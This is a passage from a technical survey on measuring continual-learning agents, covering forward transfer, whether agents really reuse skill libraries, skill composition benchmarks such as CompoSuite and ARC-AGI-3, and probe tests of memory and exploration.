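From this matrix they calculated a reference level for a sequence of $N$ tasks. For each task $t_i$ they took the best transfer from any single earlier task $t_j$, and averaged the results:

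$$\text{RT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\max_{j<i}\text{FT}(t_j, t_i)$$

The reference level for CW20 is 0.46. An agent could exceed it by drawing on several earlier tasks at once, but none of the methods, tested with 20 seeds each, came close.

| Method | Treatment of earlier learning | Final average | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Keeps training the same network | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
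| PackNet | Reserves part of the network for each task | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| A-GEM | Avoids updates that conflict with stored examples | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Discourages changes to important weights | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| L2 | Discourages changes to all weights equally | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | Keeps training on all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

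Fine-tuning and PackNet had almost the same forward transfer, although fine-tuning finished with a success rate of 5% and PackNet with 80%. Elastic weight consolidation had the second-best final average, 60%, so it is a better choice than fine-tuning for someone who still needs the old tasks. But its agents learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network did, so despite the high final average, earlier tasks on balance hindered the learning of later ones.

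Forward transfer dropped for every method in the second half of CW20, even though the agents had already learned those tasks. It fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest lost plasticity and poor exploration as possible causes. Each returning task also got a new output layer, so the agents could not simply run their old policies, though the rest of the network should still have helped.

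### Faster learning and reused skills

Forward transfer measures how earlier training affects learning on a new task, which doesn't establish whether the agent reuses earlier skills to produce its behaviour. The fine-tuned agents in Continual World learned faster than agents trained from scratch, but we can't tell from the formula whether they carried over a grasping movement or just network weights that happened to suit robot arms. Wołczyk and colleagues call what they measure "low-level transfer" and leave the reuse of whole behaviours to later work.

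Reuse can also occur without transfer. The household robot might use its old grip every time it lays a table, but if an untrained robot learns to grip within five minutes, the two robots' learning curves will be nearly identical.

Researchers can test for reuse directly by counting how often the agent calls a stored skill, and by deleting the skill and measuring how the agent's success rate changes. Suppose the robot calls its stored grip in 90 of 100 attempts at laying a table. If its success rate falls from 100% to 60% after the researchers delete the grip, the grip was contributing 40 percentage points. If the rate stays at 100%, the robot has another way of doing the job, and calling the grip made no difference to its success rate.

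Researchers can count how often an agent reuses its skills only if they can tell those skills apart. In an ordinary neural network, all skills share the same weights, so most of the counts come from language-model agents with a *skill library*, a collection of programs, proofs or written instructions that the agent can look up and add to. *LAGO* (2026) describes agents that took between 78.8% and 86.4% of their options from such a library. In one run of 150 tasks, they retrieved 276 options and created 51. But the library already held 123 options when the run started, and *LAGO* states that the percentage measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved options helped.

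*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) separates five things an evaluator can measure: whether the agent can see a skill, whether a search finds it, whether the agent loads it, whether the agent follows it, and whether the task succeeds. Agents can fail at any of these points. In tests in *Skill-Use* (2026), agents with one skill in their library usually called it when they should have. With ten skills, they missed the right one more often, mainly because they called no skill at all. Increasing the library to 30 skills made little further difference.

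Zhang shows that comparing runs in which an agent used a skill with runs in which it had no library can make a useless library look helpful. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time with or without the library, but happens to open it only in runs that are going to succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%. Separate runs with no library succeed 50% of the time, so the library appears to add 50 points.

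Running every task both with and without the library avoids this problem. But this comparison measures the library's total effect, including that of listing the skill names in the agent's instructions. The list can change the agent's behaviour even if it never opens a skill. Results for single tasks also need many runs. If an agent succeeds half the time in both conditions and each condition is run three times, about 34% of tasks will appear to go worse with the library by chance alone.

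### Libraries that agents hardly used twice

LEGO-Prover is a language-model system that writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step. It stores *lemmas*, small proved results that later proofs could build on. TroVE stores Python functions for solving mathematics problems. The papers on both systems report higher accuracy than a simpler system without a library, and attribute the gain to the libraries.

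In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the two systems' solutions for the stored items. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. In the published records of its successful attempts, 1,233 of them appeared in the instructions given to the model, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Even when the researchers searched only for a lemma's name, they found just six in two solutions and none in three. TroVE had no published records, so the researchers ran it again on 3,201 questions. It ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them in correct answers. A test for perfect squares helped once more after its first use, and a test for prime numbers helped twice.

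The researchers also removed the opportunity for reuse. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question. Five ignore the library, five write a new function and five draw on the library. The researchers replaced the last five with more of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry. When they gave each problem a separate library in LEGO-Prover, the system solved one fewer problem. That test covered only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself.

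Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) found in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* that TroVE's higher accuracy came mostly from making more attempts at each question. TroVE's developers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for the same language model without a library. When the plain model also had 15 attempts per question, it reached 24%. TroVE reached 25% after the researchers corrected a mistake in how it chose among its answers, and the one-point difference is not statistically significant. Both systems choose an answer by voting, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had earlier credited for TroVE's success, but the plain model apparently had far fewer answers to vote on in the original comparison.

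LEGO-Prover's developers had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that many lemmas can't be reused directly but are "very helpful as reference examples". A mathematician might likewise adapt an old proof without copying any of it. In a second study, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this defence by measuring how much of a lemma someone would have to change for it to appear in a solution:

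$$d = \frac{\text{words deleted} + \text{words replaced}}{\text{words in the lemma}}$$

A lemma of 20 words that needs five changes scores 0.25, and an exact copy scores 0. Lemmas that the system had retrieved were closer to its solutions than other stored lemmas were, so it borrowed from them. But when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled two different solutions, retrieved lemmas did no better than the others. The system was apparently adapting each lemma for a single problem rather than reusing it across problems.

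The same study compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini, partly because a second process constantly revised the library.

| Language model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
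| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover looks better when both systems have the same number of attempts, but the advantage disappears at equal cost. These results come from small samples of the test set, so the differences are uncertain.

These studies are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't prove reuse, but they don't show that skill libraries can't work. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions used to test TroVE were too varied to show reuse, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. The studies also used language models that are now several generations old.

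### Robot agents that benefit from a library

Robot tasks have more in common, since most of them involve finding an object and picking it up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested recent language models that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. To separate the library's effect from that of extra attempts, they compared three conditions with the same total time per task. The agent had one long session with its inherited library ($L$), one long session with no library ($V$), or three short sessions with no library, from which the researchers kept the best program ($B$). The advantage of the library condition over repeated attempts then splits into two parts:

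$$L - B = (V - B) + (L - V)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of one long session over several short ones, and the second is the benefit of the library. The long session helped most when a model needed more than one short session's time to get its first success. The library helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably. It added an average of 12.0 points when the success rate without it was between 30% and 80%, but only 0.9 points when that rate was higher and 3.0 points when it was lower. Weak models rarely reused what they had saved. DeepSeek-v4-flash, for instance, used library code in only 20% of its programs for RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks.

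On RoboLab, the library raised Kimi-k3's success rate from 30.1% to 51.9%. In one of these tasks, Wang and colleagues could trace the improvement to a reused skill. The robot had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without the library, Kimi-k3's program lowered the gripper's fingers onto the banana and failed in all ten tests. With the library, the program succeeded in all ten by calling a skill that the agent had written for an earlier banana task. That skill found the banana's long axis and gripped across it.

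A library can also lower an agent's score. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that another model had built. Wang and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs carried over from task to task along with useful code.

### Skills that agents use without succeeding

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separately scores the quality of a skill, its use during a task and the outcome. The skills are written instructions for 20 kinds of office and programming work, such as filling in court forms or fixing a security bug, with 100 variants in all. Six language models wrote skills by four methods. In One-Shot, the model writes the skill once, and in Self Feedback, it tries the skill out and revises it. In Teacher Feedback, it can question a teacher who has seen human-written skills. Skill Creator is a structured procedure with automatic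 checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks with every set of skills.

A language model judged the quality of each set of skills by how many of a good solution's key points it covered and by how clear and safe it was. The researchers measured use by recording the share of the supplied skills that the solving agent called and by comparing its steps with those of a successful run. They measured the outcome by accuracy and the amount of text processed.

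| Source of skills | Key points covered | Skills used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | | | 10.2% |
| One-Shot | 37.3% | 71.0% | 30.4% |
| Self Feedback | 36.6% | 66.9% | 31.1% |
| Teacher Feedback | 40.1% | 60.2% | 27.5% |
| Skill Creator | 41.1% | 84.5% | 27.3% |
| Human authors | 92.8% | 87.7% | 74.5% |

Human-written skills came first on all three measures, but the four automatic methods ranked differently on each. Among those four, Skill Creator's skills covered the most key points and the agent used them most often, yet they led to the lowest accuracy. Self Feedback had the lowest coverage of the four and the highest accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between repeated trials, so they don't establish which method is best. But the agent used Skill Creator's skills almost as often as the human-written ones and was far less successful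 with them.

Skill usage and accuracy differ even more on some individual tasks. When the agent had to calculate a weighted GDP figure, it used 86% of the skills from Skill Creator and never got the right answer. With human-written skills, it succeeded on 83% of the variants. On a task about analysing GitHub projects, it used only 33% of the skills from Teacher Feedback but reached 93% accuracy. A low usage rate isn't necessarily bad, because an agent that needs one skill out of three and calls only that one has a usage rate of 33%.

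A skill with a higher quality score can also be harder to reuse. For a task about earthquakes and tectonic plates, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that covered more key points than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But Opus had hard-coded the name of one plate and one map projection, so its skill failed on variants that needed others. Sonnet's skill checked what the data contained before choosing a plate and projection.

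Zhong and colleagues wrote each skill from one variant of a task and tested it on all the variants. Accuracy on the new variants was about as high as on the original. Reusing a skill across versions of one task is easier than carrying it to a different task, but some skills still made the agent worse. When the agent had to organise messy files, it succeeded on 33% of the variants with no skills and on 14% with skills from Skill Creator, although it used 87.5% of those skills.

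## Does success on separate tasks show that skills can be combined?

A robot that can open a cupboard, pick up a cup and carry a cup across the room may still fail to fetch a cup from the cupboard. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treat combining learned skills into new plans as a separate requirement. They point out that a high total return across several tasks doesn't show that a single agent has all the abilities it will need over its lifetime.

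Agents can combine skills in several ways. In a *sequence*, the agent finishes one skill before starting another. At other times it has to satisfy several goals at once. In the Pacman example from *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017), the player does better with a route that collects food while avoiding ghosts than by switching between the two. *Recombination* means putting familiar parts together in a way the agent has never practised, such as gripping a plate with an arm that has only held boxes. Being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the others, and *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure any of them.

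### Where sequences break

Suppose each of the robot's three skills succeeds in 90% of separate tests. If their successes are independent, the whole sequence should succeed in 0.9³, or 72.9%, of attempts.

Now suppose the measured success rate is 30%. If each of the three skills still failed only 10% of the time, at most 30% of attempts would fail, even if no two failures fell in the same attempt. The success rate would then be at least 70%, so at least one skill must work less well in the sequence than it did alone.

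The likeliest cause is a failed handover, in which one skill ends in a state from which the next cannot start. The cupboard skill might end with the gripper still hooked around the door handle, while the robot has only practised picking up cups with its gripper free. The door is open, so the separate test counts a success. To find the fault, evaluators can run the whole sequence many times and measure how often each skill succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded:

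$$P(\text{all}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2)$$

If the three rates are 90%, 37% and 90%, the problem is in the transition from opening the door to picking up the cup. Evaluators can confirm this by freeing the gripper by hand and checking whether the second rate returns to 90%.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, derive a limit on how much can go wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the agent's average error rate on separate tasks, $q(c)$ the share of those tasks that present situation $c$, and $\mu_t(c)$ the probability of meeting $c$ at step $t$ of the combined task if there have been no mistakes so far. Then

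$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,\epsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{\sum_t \mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

If the separate tests present the same situations as the sequence, in the same proportions, $C$ equals the number of steps. For the robot, this gives a maximum failure rate of 3 × 0.1, or 30%, as before. But suppose the gripper is hooked around the handle in every combined attempt and in only 2% of the separate tests. A robot that always fails in that position, and nowhere else, scores 98% on the separate tests and 0% on the sequence. Here $C$ is 50, so the formula gives a maximum failure rate of 100%.

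A continual learner can also break a sequence that used to work, because practice can change where an option can start and when it stops. If the robot learns to open the cupboard faster by leaving the door half open, its score for opening doors goes up, but the door now gets in the way of its unchanged cup skill. A performance matrix would show no forgetting, because each skill still passes its own test. Evaluators therefore need to retest whole sequences after each stage of training, even if every individual skill has improved.

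### Combining goals with logic

For some tasks, we can work out mathematically what an agent should be able to do with the skills it has. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) combine tasks using "and", "or" and "not". An agent that has learned to visit the top rooms of a building and to visit the left rooms should be able to visit the top left room without further training.

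The method assumes that all tasks share the same states and actions and that each action has a predictable result. The tasks may differ only in the reward for reaching a goal that ends the episode. The full set of logical rules holds only if that reward has just two possible values, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted goals.

Agents commonly learn a *value function*, which predicts the return from taking an action in a given state and acting well afterwards. A value function is not enough for combining tasks. If an agent has learned to visit either top room and is now near the top right one, its value function reflects the return from reaching that room and may contain no information about how to reach the top left one.

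Nangue Tasse and colleagues train an *extended value function*, $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$, which predicts return separately for each goal $g$. During training, the agent receives a large penalty if it ends the episode at any goal other than $g$. It so learns how to reach every goal and how much each is worth in the current task, including goals that the task gives it no reason to visit.

The best route to a particular room is the same in every task, because only the reward at the end differs. The agent can therefore combine tasks $A$ and $B$ by combining their values goal by goal:

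$$\bar{Q}_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B), \qquad \bar{Q}_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B)$$

$$\bar{Q}_{\text{not } A} = \bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}} - \bar{Q}_A$$

Here $\bar{Q}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{Q}_{\text{none}}$ are the values when every goal is desirable and when none is. The agent then picks the goal with the highest combined value and takes the best action towards it.

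For example, suppose each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, reaching a wanted room adds 2 and reaching an unwanted room adds 0. The agent is 12 steps from the top left room, 5 from the top right, 14 from the bottom left and 10 from the bottom right.

| Task | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (learned) | 0.8 | 1.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Left (learned) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
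| Top and left | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Top or left | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Not top | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

In each row, the room with the highest number is the right destination. For "top and left" the agent walks past the nearer top right room, and for "not top" it goes to the bottom right room, which gave no reward in either of the learned tasks.

$K$ suitable base tasks can express $2^{2^K}$ tasks. Two base tasks give 16, which covers every selection from the four rooms. An evaluator can therefore train an agent on two tasks and test it on the others, knowing that the agent already has the information to solve them. In a video game with objects in two shapes and three colours, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to collect blue objects and to collect squares. Without further training, it could then collect blue squares, anything blue or square, and anything blue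 or square but not both. The proof assumes exact values, but the agent in the game had only a neural network's estimates. In other experiments with unpredictable moves and rewards along the way, the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it.

The method combines goals that end an episode, so it can find an object that is both blue and square. It assumes that tasks have the same rewards until the end of an episode, so it doesn't cover combinations that depend on what happens along the way, such as avoiding ghosts while collecting food.

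### Playing skills like chords

*The Option Keyboard* (2021) combines skills in a way that can handle goals that matter throughout a task. It compares basic skills to the keys of a piano and combined skills to chords. Each skill has its own *pseudo-reward*, a signal that measures one kind of result and need not be part of the actual task. For a household robot, one pseudo-reward might count cups collected and another might measure noise.

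The agent learns to predict how much of each pseudo-reward it would collect by following each of its skills. To play a chord, it gives every pseudo-reward a weight. If $Q_i^{j}(s,a)$ is the predicted total of pseudo-reward $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows skill $j$, the combined value of the action is

$$Q_w(s,a) = \max_j \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{j}(s,a)$$

A fast skill might collect five cups and make four units of noise, while a careful one collects three cups and makes one unit. With a weight of 1 on cups and −1 on noise, the fast skill is worth 1 and the careful one 2, so the robot takes the careful skill's next action. It repeats the comparison at every step and can do something that neither skill would do alone. Unlike the Boolean method, this method doesn't guarantee the best behaviour, since the robot considers only the skills it already has.

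The experiments in *The Option Keyboard* covered a resource management problem and navigation by a simulated four-legged robot. However, according to *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021), published results with the keyboard had relied on basic skills designed by people. Success in such a test shows that an agent can combine well-chosen skills, but doesn't show that it can find them itself. The 2021 paper tries to close this gap by building the keyboard from options that the agent discovers.

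### New combinations of robots, objects and obstacles

CompoSuite, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, tests recombination on a larger scale. Its 256 tasks are all the combinations of four arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives. In one task, an arm has to reach around a wall, pick up a dumbbell and put it in a bin. In another, a different arm has to reach through a doorway, pick up a plate and place it on a shelf. Every movement has to suit all four parts of the task at the same time, so the parts don't form a sequence.

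CompoSuite trained two kinds of agent with PPO. The multi-task agent used one network for all tasks. The modular agent had a separate small network for each arm, object, obstacle and objective, and connected the four that a task required. Both agents received a code that identified the parts of the current task. CompoSuite then tested them on combinations they had never practised, without further training.

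| Training tasks | Multi-task agent: success on new tasks | Modular agent: success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of the 256 tasks | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of the 256 tasks | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 tasks for one arm | 49% | 12% |
| 56 tasks, only one of them "pick and place" | 9% | 1% |

After training on 56 tasks, the two agents did about equally well on those tasks, but the multi-task agent succeeded on more than twice as many new ones. After training on 224 tasks, the modular agent did much better on both practised and new tasks. Success on practised tasks therefore indicated which agent was better at new tasks when there were 224 training tasks, but not when there were 56.

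The last row is the hardest test, because the agents had seen the objective "pick and place" in only one combination and had to apply it in the others. The multi-task agent succeeded on 30% of the new pick-and-place tasks that used the same arm as the training task, but on only 3% of those with another arm. It had mostly learned to pick and place with that particular arm rather than in general.

An agent might also pass such a test by reusing its policy for the most similar training task. To check this, the developers found the training task whose policy worked best on each new task, and compared the success rates. These were only weakly related, so simple copying is unlikely. Giving the agents a code with the wrong arm, object or objective lowered their scores considerably, so they were using those parts of the code.

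Average return is harder to interpret because CompoSuite rewards partial progress, such as reaching the object and lifting it. In the test with one pick-and-place task, the multi-task agent had an average return of about 75 on new tasks while completing 9% of them. An episode can earn at most 500, so the completed tasks account for less than 50 of those 75 points, and the rest must come from failed attempts.

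These results come from three seeds and a single learning algorithm. In *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2022) tested methods that learn from recorded robot data instead of by trial and error. The methods partly learned the training tasks but did not generalise to unseen ones.

### Language models that chain functions

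Pretraining makes recombination harder to test, because the internet text used to train a language model may already contain the supposedly new combination. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16".

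The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, what each function does. They showed it the definitions, collected its correct answers, and trained it on those answers with the definitions removed. From then on, the model saw only the functions' names. In a second stage, they trained it on half of the functions and tested it on combinations of functions from the other half. A problem with two functions asks for the result of applying one function to the output of the other.

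| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Imitating correct answers on pairs | | 15% | at most 2.6% | |

The first row gives measured results for the kind of failure in the robot example. If the model got each function right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 81% of the problems with two functions and 73% of those with three. The other two rows separate the effect of practising on pairs from the effect of reinforcement learning. Practising on pairs was not enough by itself, since the model that imitated correct answers did poorly even on new pairs.

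To see what was going wrong, Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the answers to problems with three functions. Models that had not been trained on pairs by reinforcement learning ignored the combination in more than half of their answers, often working out only one function. In more than a third, they misunderstood how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model's accuracy on three functions was still only 27%, but it never ignored the combination, and most of its errors were mistakes in a single function.

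The training also helped with Countdown, a different kind of problem in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of the problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on a mix of single string functions and pairs of them raised this to 35%, although that stage included no Countdown problems. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

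### Did reinforcement learning teach the models to combine?

*OMEGA* (2025) had earlier reported more pessimistic results. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models almost always failed problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no incentive to learn to combine skills, and their own results for single functions agree with *OMEGA*'s.

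In a later study, *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to solve arithmetic problems in an invented number system. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. The model improved a lot if it had seen worked examples of two-part chains before reinforcement learning, but not at all if it had seen only the separate skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine skills but does not create it, and they describe their results as "in tension" with those of Yuan and colleagues.

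The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started training with the easiest combinations, pairs, which a model can sometimes solve by chance, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. A model that never solves such a chain never receives a reward to learn from, as happened to PPO in Kangaroo without monkeys. The two studies also used models of different sizes, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

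Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the same dispute using a network whose entire training history they knew. The network first learned chains of simple symbol replacements, then practised with a reward only for correct final answers. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which describes the same set-up, reports that the network learned to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before this practice, even with many more attempts. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can build combinations of skills and does more than make existing answers more frequent.

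Whichever explanation is right, performance on separate skills poorly predicted performance when they were combined. He and colleagues trained three language models to work with data structures, such as lists and search trees. One group practised single operations, like inserting a number, and another practised series of operations. Practising single operations helped little or not at all with series, while practising series also improved or preserved performance on single operations. The gap was widest when the model had to work out several branches and merge the results. Every model was nearly perfect on single operations there, but those that had practised only these soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

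A test with longer chains requires a model both to combine skills in new ways and to handle a longer problem. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse these two abilities. A model that can apply two functions but not six may fail only because it loses track. To separate the two, evaluators can keep the number of steps constant and change how the steps fit together, or keep the pattern and add steps.

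### ARC-AGI-3 and games that build on earlier levels

In all of these tests, the researchers decided in advance which skills the agent would learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, leaves the agent to discover them. It consists of simple games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, what the rules are and how to win.

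Each game has at least six levels and more than one rule to discover. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. The designers ruled out games whose later levels are only bigger or faster, and checked that random play could not beat the later levels even with a million moves. They also required every game to differ from the others, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can combine what it has just learned, rather than whether it can carry skills from one game to the next. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, and 110 more that the organisers withhold for testing.

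The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs a larger number $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

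An agent scores 25% if it needs 80 actions where people need 40, and 1% if it needs 400. It scores nothing on levels it doesn't complete, and later levels count for more.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. These initial scores don't cover models released since. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a small reinforcement learning system called StochasticGoose scored 12.58% in a July 2025 preview. But the preview was a separate test, so the two figures don't show a decline.

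A score below 1% is also ambiguous, because an agent could get it by completing hardly any levels or by completing every level with more than ten times as many actions as a person. A low score doesn't prove that an agent can't combine rules, since the agent may never have discovered them or may have trouble making out the objects on the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on the benchmark depends on perception rather than planning. To isolate the ability to combine rules, evaluators would need to report results for each level and look at how agents do on a later level after beating the levels that introduced its rules.

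## What can targeted test questions reveal that reward cannot?

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show which ability an agent lacks. One remedy is to test each ability separately, as Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) proposed in *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning*. They accepted that reward defines success but thought lifetime reward and average reward per step might not tell researchers enough, so they suggested asking an agent *probe questions* from time to time and measuring how accurate its answers are.

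Khetarpal and colleagues later listed seven probes to report alongside return. The examples here apply them to the household robot.

| Probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Forgetting and transfer | Can it still fetch cups after learning to fold towels? |
| Skill reuse | Does it use its cup grip when laying a table? |
| Skill composition | Can it fetch a cup from a closed cupboard? |
| Planning | Does it clear the table before changing the tablecloth? |
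| Cause and effect | Can it predict that pulling the tablecloth will move the plates? |
| Unfamiliar situations | How well does it do in a new flat, at first and after practice? |
| Qualitative analysis | What do its routes and predictions suggest it has learned? |

### Questions about the future

Schaul and colleagues wanted questions whose answers the agent could check against its own later experience. They recommended stating them as *general value functions*, which have three parts: a signal to add up, a policy to follow and a time horizon. If $C$ is the signal, $\pi$ the policy and $\gamma$ the discount factor that sets the horizon, the correct answer in state $s$ is

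$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} C_{t+k} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

When the signal is the reward and the policy is the agent's own, this is the ordinary expected return. But the signal can be anything the agent can measure, and the policy can be one it never uses. For example, we could test whether the robot can predict how soon it would hit something if it drove straight ahead. The signal is 1 at the first collision and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a wall three steps away, the correct answer is 0.9², or 0.81. A prediction of 0.39 would correspond to a wall about ten steps away. A robot that always keeps to a familiar route could make this mistake about every wall in the flat without losing any reward.

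With $\gamma = 0$, only the next step counts. If the signal is 1 when the next state is $s'$ and 0 otherwise, the answer is the probability that an action leads to $s'$. An agent that can answer this for every state and action has a one-step *world model*. People also use this term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Questions with longer horizons remain useful because small errors add up when an agent chains one-step predictions. If its errors are independent, a model that predicts each next step correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

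Most agents don't output such predictions, so researchers infer them from an agent's behaviour in a specially built environment or try to read them from its network.

### Testing memory and exploration separately

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presented bsuite, a collection of small tests. Each test targets one ability and comes in a range of difficulties. The tests still use reward, but the environments are so simple that an agent can hardly earn it without that ability.

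In the memory test, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and has to choose the matching action at the last. Episodes last from 1 to 100 steps. In the exploration test, called deep sea, the agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, but an agent that goes right every time earns an extra reward of 1. The small penalties therefore draw the agent away from the best policy. An agent that moves at random finds the reward with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode, so it should find the reward about ten times in 10,000 episodes on a grid of size 10, but its chance per episode falls to about one in a million on a grid of size 20.

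Osband and colleagues compared three agents. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing in the memory test once episodes were longer than one step. A2C, whose network has a memory, did well up to 30 steps and was essentially guessing beyond that. The researchers attributed this sharp limit to having trained its network on stretches of 30 steps. In the deep sea test, only Bootstrapped DQN did well, and it kept learning as the grid grew to size 50. Averaging the two tests would hide that A2C and Bootstrapped DQN have opposite strengths.

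### Remembering a sign or learning to look for it

An agent that fails a memory test may have a good memory but be unable to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) separates memory from credit assignment with two T-shaped mazes. In both, the agent walks along a corridor to a junction and has to turn towards a goal on one side or the other. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts where it can see a sign showing the correct side. In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent must first step away from the junction to read it.

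Both mazes require the agent to remember the sign until the end, but they differ in how long the agent must wait to see the benefit of a good action. Let $G_n(h,a)$ be the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. Ni and colleagues define the credit assignment length as the smallest $n$ at which the best action $a^*$ has earned more than any worse action $a'$:

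$$c(h) = \min\{\, n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \text{ for every worse } a' \,\}$$

In the Passive T-Maze, this length is 1 because the agent receives a small penalty as soon as it delays. In the Active T-Maze, stepping back to read the sign brings no reward until the final turn, so the length spans the whole episode.

Ni and colleagues compared agents that use *LSTMs*, which update a running summary of the past, with agents that use *Transformers*, which can look back at the whole episode. In the Passive T-Maze, the best possible return is 1.0, and an agent that guesses at the junction averages 0.5. Transformer agents solved mazes of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The Transformers could remember for much longer than 250 steps, and their returns showed that they were reaching the junction, so the researchers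 concluded that their failure came from poor credit assignment. The comparison is convincing because the two mazes are nearly identical.

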